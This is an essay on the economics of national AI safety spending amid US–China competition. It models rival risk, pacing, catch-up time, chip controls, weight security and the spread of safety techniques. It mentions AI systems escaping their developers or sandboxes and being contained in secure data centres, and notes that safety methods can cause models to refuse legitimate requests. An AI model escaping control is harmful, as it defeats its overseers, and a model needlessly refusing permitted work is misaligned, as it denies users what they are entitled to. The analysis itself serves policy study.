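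With a five-year gap, the $400 billion programme would pay for itself even if the rival were certain to cause a catastrophe, because five more years of life for 340,000 people are worth $425 billion. With a one-year gap, the break-even level of rival risk rises only from 88 to about 90 percent. The shorter gap is more realistic while Chinese models trail American ones by months, so a ministry shouldn't expect the extra years to justify a programme that isn't worth its cost without them. There are also no extra years to count if the rival's catastrophe would come before the home country's.

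These sums also assume that the two risks are independent and that people would pay for large reductions in risk at the same rate as for small ones. They leave out any benefits of safety work short of preventing a catastrophe, such as stopping ordinary cyberattacks. They also hold the rival's risk fixed, which favours the waste argument if safety work at home also makes the rival safer.

### Three kinds of public good

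Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. Protection from an AI catastrophe fits this description across borders. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in the 1980s that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways, and Scott Barrett later sorted international problems along the same lines. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of that name, describes three kinds:

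- Summation, or aggregate effort: every country's contribution adds to the total. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an example, which is why the world could manage without Monaco.
- Weakest link: the result depends on whoever does least. Polio remains a threat everywhere until the last country gets rid of it.
- Best shot, or single best effort: the result depends on whoever does most. If one country can deflect an asteroid, everybody is safe.

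The waste argument depends on AI safety being a weakest-link good, meaning that the world is only as safe as its most reckless developer. If that developer is Chinese, more care in California achieves nothing. Trump's remark that winning would help with the risks fits a best-shot good instead, where one successful country can protect everyone. A person who uses both arguments is claiming that American success will protect Americans even though American safety work can't.

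Independent risks follow none of the three rules. Suppose home developers have a 90 percent chance of causing no catastrophe and the rival's developers have a 50 percent chance. The table gives the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe, in percent, and how it would change if either country's chance rose by 5 points. The summation row averages the two chances to keep the result on the same scale.

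| How safety combines | Now | Home rises to 95 | Rival rises to 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation (the average) | 70 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Best shot (the higher) | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Weakest link (the lower) | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Independent risks (the product) | 45 | 47.5 | 49.5 |

With independent risks, progress in the more dangerous country is worth more, as it is with a weakest link, but progress in the safer country still helps. Economists call goods like this "weaker-link" goods. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, uses the term for goods in which effort above the lowest contribution still helps, but by less and less. Burnett's example is keeping out foreign pests, where one region's precautions protect it less if its neighbour is careless. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, places weaker-link and "better-shot" goods between two extremes, Hirshleifer's weakest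 link and best shot.

So the figures support a milder criticism than waste. In the example, 5 points of safety in the rival country do 1.8 times as much good as 5 points at home, so a ministry that could buy either at the same price should buy the rival's. In practice it may have no way to do that, and when it sets a budget, the ministry has to compare what the next billion dollars would do in each place.

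The weakest-link rule would be exactly right if a single unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control very advanced AI, decided the outcome in both countries. Suppose this difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Home precautions are good enough for any difficulty up to 90, and the rival's for any difficulty up to 50, so both countries succeed only if the difficulty is 50 or less. Raising the home standard from 90 to 95 would help only if the difficulty were between 90 and 95. In that case the rival would already have failed, and the extra spending would only buy time.

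The risks from different countries' developers are probably partly shared and partly independent. Developers everywhere use similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could cause all of them to fail together, but an escape from a badly built sandbox or a terrorist's choice of model depends on local circumstances. A ministry that thinks fully shared and fully independent risks equally likely should expect half of the 2.5-point gain in the table, which is still substantial. The correlation between developers' risks seems a better reason to doubt the value of domestic safety work than the rival's recklessness alone, and the people quoted in the 2026 debate don't mention it.

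A weakest-link world would not necessarily justify cutting American safety spending either. The weak link is the country whose developers are most likely to cause a catastrophe. In late 2026, on most assumptions about developers' care and China's lag, that is the United States, because its systems are more capable. The argument would then support cuts in Chinese spending instead. If China were the weak link, the sensible response would be to help make Chinese AI safer. Anomaly notes that weakest-link goods give every nation a reason to contribute to the stability of all the others, just as countries that have eliminated polio have a reason to help eradicate it elsewhere. Hirshleifer also found that voluntary contributions fall short by much less for weakest-link goods than for other kinds, since nobody can leave the job to somebody else.

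### Risk that money cannot remove

The dollar example assumes that a given sum buys a given cut in risk. Jones's model is more careful about this, because it allows for a part of the danger that no amount of money can remove. People divide their income between consumption and reducing AI risk for a period of ten years. At the end there is a single moment at which a catastrophe may kill everyone, with probability

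$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, x is the amount people spend, α measures how well the spending works, and φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove. The exponential term shrinks towards zero as x grows, but the risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀.

In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half, so the risk can never fall below 0.5 percent. Spending a whole year's national income on safety would remove half of the removable risk, leaving 0.75 percent. Jones then finds the level of spending at which the last dollar does as much good as it would if consumed. The resulting levels are large as a share of national income in each of the ten years.

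| Assumption | Best spending, percent of income | Risk left, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Spending can remove only 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Spending can remove 80 percent of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| Total risk is 0.5 percent instead of 1 | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Spending works less well | 7.2 | 0.93 |

For the United States, 15.8 percent of income would be well over $4 trillion a year, which no government is contemplating. Jones considers the inputs very uncertain and runs the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including φ anywhere between 0 and 1. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of income. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. In slides from August 2025, Jones concludes that $100 billion a year,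 a third of a percent of American income, is straightforward to justify.

Jones's model has no second country, and the slides leave competition between developers as an open question. Someone defending the waste argument could extend the model by treating all foreign risk as risk that spending can't remove, though Jones does not propose this. If foreign developers create half of the 1 percent total risk, and spending can remove half of the domestic part, then φ, the share of total risk that spending can remove, falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In Jones's equation, this lowers the best spending level from 15.8 to 8.3 percent of income. If the foreign share is 28 percent, the best level is 12.3 percent. Once the foreign share passes about 76 percent, the best choice is to spend nothing.

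The budget falls to 8.3 percent because moving half of the total risk abroad makes the home developers less dangerous, not because foreign risk makes domestic spending wasteful. Jones's own results give the same 8.3 percent for a country with a total risk of 0.5 percent and no foreign risk. If the home risk instead stays at 1 percent and a rival adds another 1 percent, the total doubles, φ halves, and the removable risk remains half a percentage point. The best spending level in Jones's equation depends on the removable risk, not the total, so it stays at 15.8 percent.

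Jones suggests another way to account for other existential risks: giving the future less weight because people may not live to see it. For a rival, this means multiplying the value of the future by 1 − r, as in the dollar example. The best spending level then falls to 14.7 percent of income if the rival has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, to 8.3 percent if the chance is 50 percent, and to zero if it is about 76 percent.

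The figure of 76 percent therefore has two different meanings. A ministry should spend nothing if the rival has a 76 percent probability of causing a catastrophe. It should also spend nothing if the rival accounts for 76 percent of a 1 percent risk, but only because home developers pose a risk of less than a quarter of a percentage point, too little to justify the cost at Jones's prices. An official who hears that half of the risk comes from China and cuts the safety budget in half has confused a share with a probability. If the total risk is 1 percent, China's share reduces the value of American safety work by about half of one percent.

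### When slowing down gives up the lead

The objection is much stronger against pacing than against safety spending, because delay at home can change which country is ahead and therefore change the rival's risk. In the low-risk example, 10 percent at home and 5 percent abroad make a total of 14.5 percent. If a slowdown halves the home risk to 5 percent and nothing changes abroad, the total falls to about 9.8 percent. If the slowdown also doubles the rival's risk to 10 percent, the total returns to 14.5 percent. Any larger increase in the rival's risk leaves the home country's citizens at greater risk than if their own developers had not slowed down.

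More generally, a slowdown backfires if it reduces the rival's chance of avoiding a catastrophe by a larger factor than it raises the home country's. The monthly risk ceiling in Gan's model backfires in this way. It raises the leader's chance from 25 to 35 percent, a factor of 1.4, but cuts the follower's from 80 to roughly 10 percent, a factor of eight. The long pause at the start of the same model also uses up the leader's advantage, yet it greatly lowers the total risk if the first arrival ends the danger. Whether giving up the lead raises the risk depends on when the delay comes, how careful the rival is and whether the leader still finishes first.

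Amodei largely accepts this point. The pacing plan calls for companies in democracies to slow down together and, Qi reports, for tighter controls on chip exports to China and on distillation by Chinese laboratories. Amodei believes the United States would keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. But the plan's goal is an extra year or two of safety work, which is at least as long as the whole American lead, so the United States could not slow down that much alone and stay ahead. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" is what to do if China and other adversaries don't slow down too.

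Two other writers believe the United States can influence China's pace. Smith thinks supporters of AI safety have to find a way to make China "properly scared" as well. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. If either approach worked, the premise that the rival will build advanced AI whatever the home country does would be false, and the case against pacing that rests on it would fail.

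Until then, a government can judge each policy by how many months of the lead it uses up. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead if it held back American AI as a whole for all six weeks, though Lifland's group estimates the real delay at two or three days. Spending more on testing, security or alignment research uses up almost none of the lead if the money doesn't come out of capability research.

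## How a lead can make domestic safety reduce foreign risk

When a country's developers are ahead, spending on domestic safety may also reduce the risk from a rival's AI, though the waste argument depends on this being impossible. If the country finishes a safe and very capable system first, that system might protect its citizens from the rival's later ones. While it is ahead, it can also slow down for some months without falling behind. It also controls things the rival wants, especially chips, and could use them to influence how the rival builds AI.

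### Protection from a safe first system

Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. Parrack estimates that with nine times China's computing power, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several defenders against every Chinese attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

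Against hackers, the defenders would find and repair software flaws before anyone exploited them. Against a pathogen, they could spot the outbreak early and design a vaccine, though people would still have to manufacture it and agree to take it. A Chinese system that escaped its developers would be harder to deal with because it would probably get its first chips in China, where American defenders can't work unless Beijing lets them in or Washington attacks.

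The United States could also try to stop the Chinese programme before anything went wrong. That might take what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a country to "achieve complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing assumes AI could give a superpower such an advantage, and that this assumption needs its own argument. Bauschard is also doubtful, and would ask whether a claimed lead holds up outside benchmarks, can defeat the other side's countermeasures and will outlast the next model release.

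Under Gan's two assumptions about when the danger ends, the first system removes either all of the rival's later danger or none of it. Real defences would probably remove some. The table extends Gan's hazards to the cases in between, for the example in which the leader's full-speed risk is 75 percent. It gives the worldwide risk in percent, with and without the policy of moving a quarter of the leader's computing power from serving customers to safety.

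| Share of the rival's later danger that the defences remove | Leader races | Leader adds safety work | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 0.7 |
| Half | 97 | 93 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 86 | 70 | 16 |
| All | 80 | 57 | 23 |

Defences that remove half of the danger help little here, because the remaining half still makes a catastrophe nearly certain. If the leader's full-speed risk is 10 percent, the safety work lowers the total risk by between 4 and 5.5 percentage points, however good the defences are. The defences then matter much more, since complete ones would cut the total risk under racing from 32 to 12 percent.

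This protection exists only if the leader finishes without a catastrophe. In the 75 percent example, the chance of that is 20 percent if the leader races and 43 percent if it does the extra safety work. The extra domestic safety work therefore more than doubles the chance that there will be any defences against the rival's systems.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

A lead also buys time, and usually more time than its length in months suggests. Each month the follower's own research adds a roughly fixed amount, a, and diffusion, meaning what it copies, learns or steals from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops, the gap G therefore shrinks by a + δG a month. Gan shows that the follower draws level after

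$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months, where G₀ is the gap when the leader stops.

Suppose the leader pauses when it is 100 units ahead and the follower is advancing 16.6 units a month, which puts the follower six months behind. The follower's own research supplies 3.4 of those units and diffusion the other 13.2. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. The gap is 59 units after three months, 31 after six and 13 after nine. It closes after twelve months, when the follower is moving at 3.4 units a month, instead of the six months it would take at a constant speed. So a six-month lead can allow a pause of about a year.

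The formula shows how both figures could be true, but it isn't evidence that they are, because Gan chose the amount of diffusion to match the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate. For catch-up to take a year, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of Chinese progress if the lead were four months instead of six, and 58 percent if it were eight.

If Chinese developers do more of the work themselves, the pause gets shorter. Gan holds the lag at six months and varies how much of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

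| Share from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 13 percent | 12.0 months |
| 61 percent | 27 percent | 9.1 months |
| 41 percent | 42 percent | 7.6 months |
| None | 71 percent | 6.0 months |

The top row, on which all of Gan's main results rest, assumes very weak Chinese research. It has the follower working at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which is what it would reach with only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. If so, the Chinese laboratory works at 53 percent of the American speed, and in Gan's equations it would catch up in about seven months. The claim that a six-month lead gives the leader a year therefore depends on how much China copies, and a minister who hears it should ask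 what the evidence for that is.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this their main point. They think a government planning to slow down should ask what the gap would become if it did. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the use of American models in research. Distillation worries them most, because it may matter a great deal and looks comparatively fixable.

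A country that slows down also slows any rival that depends on copying it. In the example, the follower's speed falls by four fifths once the leader has stopped and the gap has closed. The AI Futures Project counts this as a reason for domestic pacing, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The essay *America First* suggests that American action alone might slow the whole world, without a treaty. It adds that American companies could keep their lead and give distillers less to copy by slowing releases of new abilities more than internal research. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American ones. Holding back releases would not stop a spy inside the laboratory.

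### What security and chip controls add to the lead

A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's research or its copying. Gan uses the first two changes in the table below to represent hardware restrictions, and the last to represent better protection of algorithms. The risks are calculated on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere.

| Change | Catch-up time, months | Longest pause, months | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause |
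|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | 29% | 29% |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 13.4 | 28% | 24% |
| Follower's own research is a quarter slower | 13.5 | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 | 15.2 | 25% | 18% |

Halving diffusion lowers the worldwide risk from 29 to 18 percent. About 4 of those 11 points come from slowing the rival alone. The other 7 come only if the leader spends the extra three months on safety.

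That does not show that security is a better investment than chip controls, because Gan leaves out what each change would cost and whether anyone could achieve it. Slowing either the follower's own research or its diffusion by a small proportion does about the same good, and a 10 percent slowdown in either adds roughly 0.6 months.

The gain also looks large in the 75 percent example. If a full-speed race by the leader carries a 10 percent risk and every hazard shrinks in proportion, halving diffusion lowers the total risk from about 2.6 to 1.5 percent. That would save about 3.6 million American lives on average, worth $36 trillion at $10 million each. A security programme that achieved a thousandth of this effect would justify spending $36 billion, provided the government also used the time gained.

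Gan's model treats copying as a steady flow, but stolen model weights arrive all at once. Parrack warns that China or another state could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing weights, and cites a 2024 RAND report to show that the leading labs are not on track to withstand a state attacker. The AI Futures Project agrees that the labs are far from that standard. It therefore thinks that if the US sprinted to superhuman AI, China could have the same abilities shortly afterwards, and that slowing down while rushing to improve security might produce a larger lead at the capability level where it matters most.

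Security is the clearest case of domestic safety spending that lowers both countries' hazards. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says a secure data centre keeps spies out and a hostile AI in. California's SB 53, a law that safety advocates supported, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft.

Alexander also compares chip policies, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed sales of advanced chips to China. Alexander reckons that a tenfold advantage in computing power equals a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a drop from 10 to 2 would reduce America's advantage by 8 to 17 months, more than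 most estimates of its current lead in models.

It is less clear whether chip controls have widened the gap so far. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, expected them to do so if technical trends held. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan confirmed that export controls and a lack of capital were holding Chinese laboratories back, but put the lag at only several months or more. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was asking for tighter controls because Chinese companies were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation. Chip controls seem to slow the progress that comes from Chinese laboratories' own research. If most of the progress comes from copying, chip controls need to be combined with security measures.

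### What safety rules cost in speed

Alexander estimates that ordinary safety rules add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI systems, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. OpenAI might need $25 million to do the same work itself, or 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more that its next model was likely to cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1 percent. Outside audits and checks on where chips are might add another 1 percent.

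If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, a 2 percent loss of computing power shortens that lead by three to six days. By this reckoning, selling chips to China would shorten the lead at least 40 times as much as the safety rules would. Alexander uses the comparison against people who oppose the rules because of China but support the chip sales, and names the White House adviser David Sacks.

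Alexander wrote in 2025 about laws that mostly require companies to test and disclose. In 2026 Amodei proposed waiting periods, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the delay. The two milestones are an AI that fully automates AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

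| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule applies throughout the takeoff period. The longer waiting period would use up most of a four-to-eight-month lead if China continued at the same speed, but less than half of a twelve-month catch-up time. So whether the United States can wait that long on its own without losing its lead depends heavily on how much China copies.

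### The dispute over pacing in autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and a limit on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Bauschard reports that, in Amodei's view, democracies can slow down in the second step only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei fears that those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies avoid, and could dominate democracies militarily if they succeeded anyway.

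Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, but the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. If rivals needed a year to catch up, the lead would just cover the low end of what he wants.

Parrack thinks Amodei and others measure the wrong advantage. The American lead in models is a few months, but the lead in computing power is worth several years, and that lead becomes more useful as AI does more of the research. With about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese laboratory, an American one could match its research speed using less than a third of what it has. Or it could use twice as much for research as the Chinese laboratory does, increase its lead and still have plenty left for safety.

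The claim about increasing the lead holds only if China copies little. Doubling computing power makes research about 1.4 times as fast, while China's speed is the sum of its own research and what it copies. In Gan's formula, the lead grows only if copying supplies less than about 30 percent of Chinese progress. If copying supplies 80 percent, the leader would stay ahead, but its lead would shrink to about a tenth of its former size. The argument that America can pause for a year requires China to copy almost everything, so a government cannot rely on both arguments, though either might be right.

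Parrack also suspects that pacing would not slow development much overall, because rushing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months this year. The point is reasonable for that one company, though nobody can say how much of the delay a slower schedule would have avoided.

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing would not gain enough time. It estimates a gain of a year or so at most, while international agreements could gain years or even decades. Lifland thinks many years are needed, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for a deal with China. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume research and go as slowly as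 it could without losing.

Gan's model illustrates how much a rival restricts the leader. If an American industry that coordinated its pace had no foreign competitor, it would devote 0.06 percent of its computing power to capability research, and the risk would be 6 percent. With a rival, it would lose the lead after about 14 months at that pace. Without extra safety spending, the best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, and the worldwide risk is then 57 percent.

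Still, the two camps disagree less about the next year than they seem to. Amodei thinks a slowdown could give developers enough time to make the risk small. Lifland thinks it would not, but in the AI Futures Project's own example, risk falls from 75 to about 40 percent under domestic rules that keep the United States ahead. A finance ministry can accept that a one-year slowdown is far too short to make AI safe and still find that no other spending saves as many lives.

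A leading country that slows down would have to know when to speed up again. The AI Futures Project says the United States can do so if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. But this year's estimates of the US lead have ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months, and a government that cannot measure its lead may notice too late that it has lost it.

A leader that is overtaken may still regain the lead. Gan simulates a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower advances in secret. The follower passes it after a year, then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in the fortieth month. This result depends on the assumption that Chinese research is weak, and it would offer little reassurance if China could use two years in the lead to dominate other countries.

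### Setting terms for the rival

Anthropic wants democracies to lead so that they can shape the rules for AI, and it describes their position mainly as a large advantage in computing power that they should not squander. Terms are attractive for a safety budget because they act directly on the rival's developers. In the low-risk example, with a 10 percent risk at home and 5 percent abroad, terms that halved the foreign risk would lower the total from 14.5 to about 12.3 percent. A domestic programme would have to cut the risk at home from 10 to 7.6 percent to achieve the same reduction.

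A country could offer to sell a rival more chips in exchange for safety tests or inspections, but each chip sold would shorten its lead. By Alexander's figures, unrestricted sales would shorten the US lead by 8 to 17 months, so the United States would give up most of the time it could spend on caution in return for promises it might not be able to check. Chips that report their location seem a better option. Alexander notes that they would help governments monitor a future pause and make smuggling easier to stop.

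Access to customers gives a government less leverage. It can require tests of any model that companies sell in its market, including those from a Chinese company that wants American business. But that requirement does not affect the models the company uses at home, where it would be most likely to lose control of one, or copies that people download.

Shared safety standards may not require a lead. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Two equally advanced countries can do that, arguably more easily. The Cairo Review blames the aggressive American approach to China for undoing progress towards a global framework for AI safety. This suggests that controls meant to preserve the lead can make agreement harder to reach. The lead's contribution to standards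 is the most speculative of the three, because neither government has yet publicly traded chips for safety commitments.

### What it costs to get and keep a lead

These benefits go only to a country that is already ahead and careful. Hurrying to get ahead, or to stay there, adds risk at home. In the low-risk example, suppose that by rushing, a country would build the first system and its defences would remove the rival's entire 5 percent risk. The rush would still make citizens less safe if it raised the home risk from 10 percent to more than 14.5 percent. If the defences removed only half of the foreign risk, the limit would be 12.3 percent. Racing looks better if the rival is far more dangerous than the home developers, but on most assumptions American developers create more of the present hazard than Chinese ones do.

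Amodei rejects the idea of rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and admits a tension in Anthropic's own strategy. A company can influence others most when it leads, but leading also accelerates the field.

American spending on faster AI development also speeds up Chinese progress. In Gan's calibration, the follower gains about half of any extra American advance within six and a half months. If less of the follower's progress came from copying, this objection to going faster would be weaker, but there would also be less time for a pause.

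A lead in models may not bring much control over events either. According to Bauschard, what a country can do also depends on its factories, energy, minerals, engineers and ability to put AI to use. China could have AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals while an American company has the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of following closely in models while putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. The lead could also shrink if China pooled its chips in one project. When AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* appeared, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, so China had plenty of room to catch up by pooling.

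*Please Don't Win the AI Race* goes further, calling the push to win a major blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to stay under control. Its reasons are geopolitical, and it starts by asking Americans to imagine China in the lead. Bauschard similarly warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act.

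## Whether rivals adopt safety techniques developed abroad

Safety transfer occurs when a rival uses safety techniques developed in the home country. For example, if an American laboratory finds a better way to stop AI agents escaping from their sandboxes, it can publish the method, and a Chinese laboratory can use it. Spending on safety research at home can therefore reduce the danger from abroad, even if the home country has no lead in AI and the rival refuses every agreement.

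### Five steps from discovery to use

Several things can stop a safety technique from being adopted by a rival. Researchers have to find a technique that makes AI less dangerous. Their employer has to publish or share it, although a company may want to keep a commercial advantage or hide how its models work. The technique has to work on the rival's systems, which may have a different design or run on weaker chips. Any added expense or loss of speed and quality has to be small enough for the rival's developers to accept. Finally, they have to use it on their most dangerous models, including ones they never release.

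The odds multiply. With a four in five chance of success at every step, the whole chain succeeds about one time in three.

Suppose a technique cuts the standalone risk of any country that uses it by a tenth. In the low-risk example, with 10 percent at home and 5 percent abroad, using it only at home lowers the total by 0.95 percentage points. If the rival uses it too, the total falls by another 0.46 points. A one in three chance that the rival adopts it therefore lowers the expected total by about 0.15 points, which makes the research about a sixth more valuable. If the risks are reversed, with 5 percent at home and 10 percent abroad, the same chance of adoption makes the research about 70 percent more valuable. On most assumptions China has the lower risk of the two countries, so a Chinese ministry has more reason than an American one to hope that others copy its safety work.

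### Why a free technique may go unused

A published safety method is a public good that any laboratory can use, so companies have little reason to pay for one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies do too little safety research because the costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Competition for market share also draws their research budgets towards other things. But Trout also argues that an AI accident comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States would damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives companies some reason to help their competitors avoid one.

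If a catastrophe would kill everybody, about 17 percent of the people a safety technique saves are Chinese, 4 percent are American and less than 1 percent are British. A government that counts only its own citizens will therefore spend less on safety research than would be best for the world as a whole.

Once the research is done, the main obstacle to adopting a safety method is the burden of using it, which researchers sometimes call the alignment tax. The method may need extra computing power, slow a model down, or cause it to refuse legitimate customer requests. The company that adopts it bears all of this burden but gets only a small share of the benefit.

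Companies adopt some safety techniques without any pressure because the techniques also improve their products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that get better ratings. This makes chatbots less likely to produce harmful answers and much more pleasant to use. By contrast, a Chinese laboratory that is trying to catch up would be very unlikely to volunteer for the months of delay that the 60-to-90-day waiting period requires.

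A ministry that wants rivals to use its techniques should therefore fund work to make existing methods cheaper as well as to find new ones. If further work raises the chance that a method is cheap enough from 40 to 80 percent, it doubles the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

### What transfer is worth in Gan's model

Gan tests the effect of safety knowledge transfer under the assumption that both the leader and the follower finish, which made domestic safety work look almost useless. The table gives the total probability of catastrophe, in percent, for three assumptions about how fast the follower gains safety knowledge. The leader's normal rate is how fast it gains safety knowledge when it races.

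| What the leader does | Follower learns at half the leader's normal rate | Follower learns at the leader's normal rate | Follower learns at half the normal rate and adopts half of the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99 | 94 | 94 |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 94 | 62 | 47 |
| Puts 7.7 percent of computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety | 90 | 51 | 35 |

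The policy in the bottom row delays the leader by a year, from 18 months to 30. By Gan's equations, the leader's standalone risk is about 16 percent. The follower's is about 88 percent if it learns slowly, 41 percent if it learns at the normal rate, and 22 percent if it adopts half of what the leader discovers.

Only the last column involves transfer. A follower could reach the middle column by doing more safety research of its own, so Gan calls the international spread of safety knowledge important but not always indispensable. In the race, the last two columns are equal because the follower's half-speed learning plus half of the leader's normal progress equals the normal rate. When the leader puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety, it learns at 1.6 times the normal rate, and a follower that adds half of this to its own half-speed learning reaches 1.3 times the normal rate.

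The total falls by 9 points from the top row to the bottom row without transfer, and by 59 points with it. Some of that 59-point drop comes from the leader's slower pace.

Adoption by the follower also makes the leader's safety spending more effective when the leader doesn't slow down. If the leader diverts computing power from customers to safety and keeps its speed, total risk falls by only 0.7 points when the follower adopts nothing. Running the same equations with a follower that adopts half of the leader's progress gives a fall from 94 to about 78 percent. This is the strongest reply to the claim that domestic safety spending is wasted when a rival is reckless, though it requires the rival to be less reckless than the claim assumes.

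Gan gives no evidence that half is a realistic share. Interpolating between the columns suggests that, in the bottom row, the total would be just under 60 percent if a follower adopted a quarter of the leader's progress, and just under 80 percent if it adopted a tenth. The first few techniques do the most good, so even limited adoption would help.

The result holds at lower levels of danger. If a full-speed race by the leader carries a 10 percent risk and every hazard shrinks in proportion, the bottom row becomes roughly 16, 5 and 3 percent.

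### What Chinese developers have taken up

The clearest case of transfer is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which American laboratories developed. In 2023, Alibaba described using it on its Qwen models. Western tests have spread too. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives scores on HarmBench, an American test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The safeguards that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 also suggest that Chinese developers use methods similar to American ones, though they may have developed some of these independently.

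Researchers also carry knowledge between the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write AI papers together more often than researchers from any other pair of countries. China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent partner in 2017 and has remained so since, though most American safety papers have no foreign author.

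Rules and procedures seem to be converging. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security institute, describes a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, a Chinese safety organisation, that requires tests for extreme risks before release. The Chinese standards body TC260 is moving in the same direction, and its tier for advanced systems starts near 10²⁶ training calculations. An American executive order used that number in 2023, and South Korea now uses it as a reference point, so at least one of the three probably copied it from another.

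However, a framework from a research laboratory doesn't bind Moonshot AI or DeepSeek. Several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry, as Bucknall and colleagues note, but none of the three Chinese companies in the 2026 safety index had published a framework of its own. The evidence shows that Chinese developers know these methods and use some of them, but nobody has measured how much less dangerous their models are as a result.

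Knowledge also moves from China to the United States. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and that American officials designing such a scheme could learn from how it worked. Advances in capability have spread in both directions for years. A Microsoft team in Beijing introduced deep residual networks in 2015, which made it practical to train much larger models.

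A company can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards. A company that distils an American model collects its answers to useful questions. It has little reason to collect refusals, and it can't collect the filters that American companies run around their public services, because those are separate programs. Moonshot AI may be an example. American agencies accuse it of distillation, and the safeguards on its Kimi K3 failed in the British and American tests, but nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from American models.

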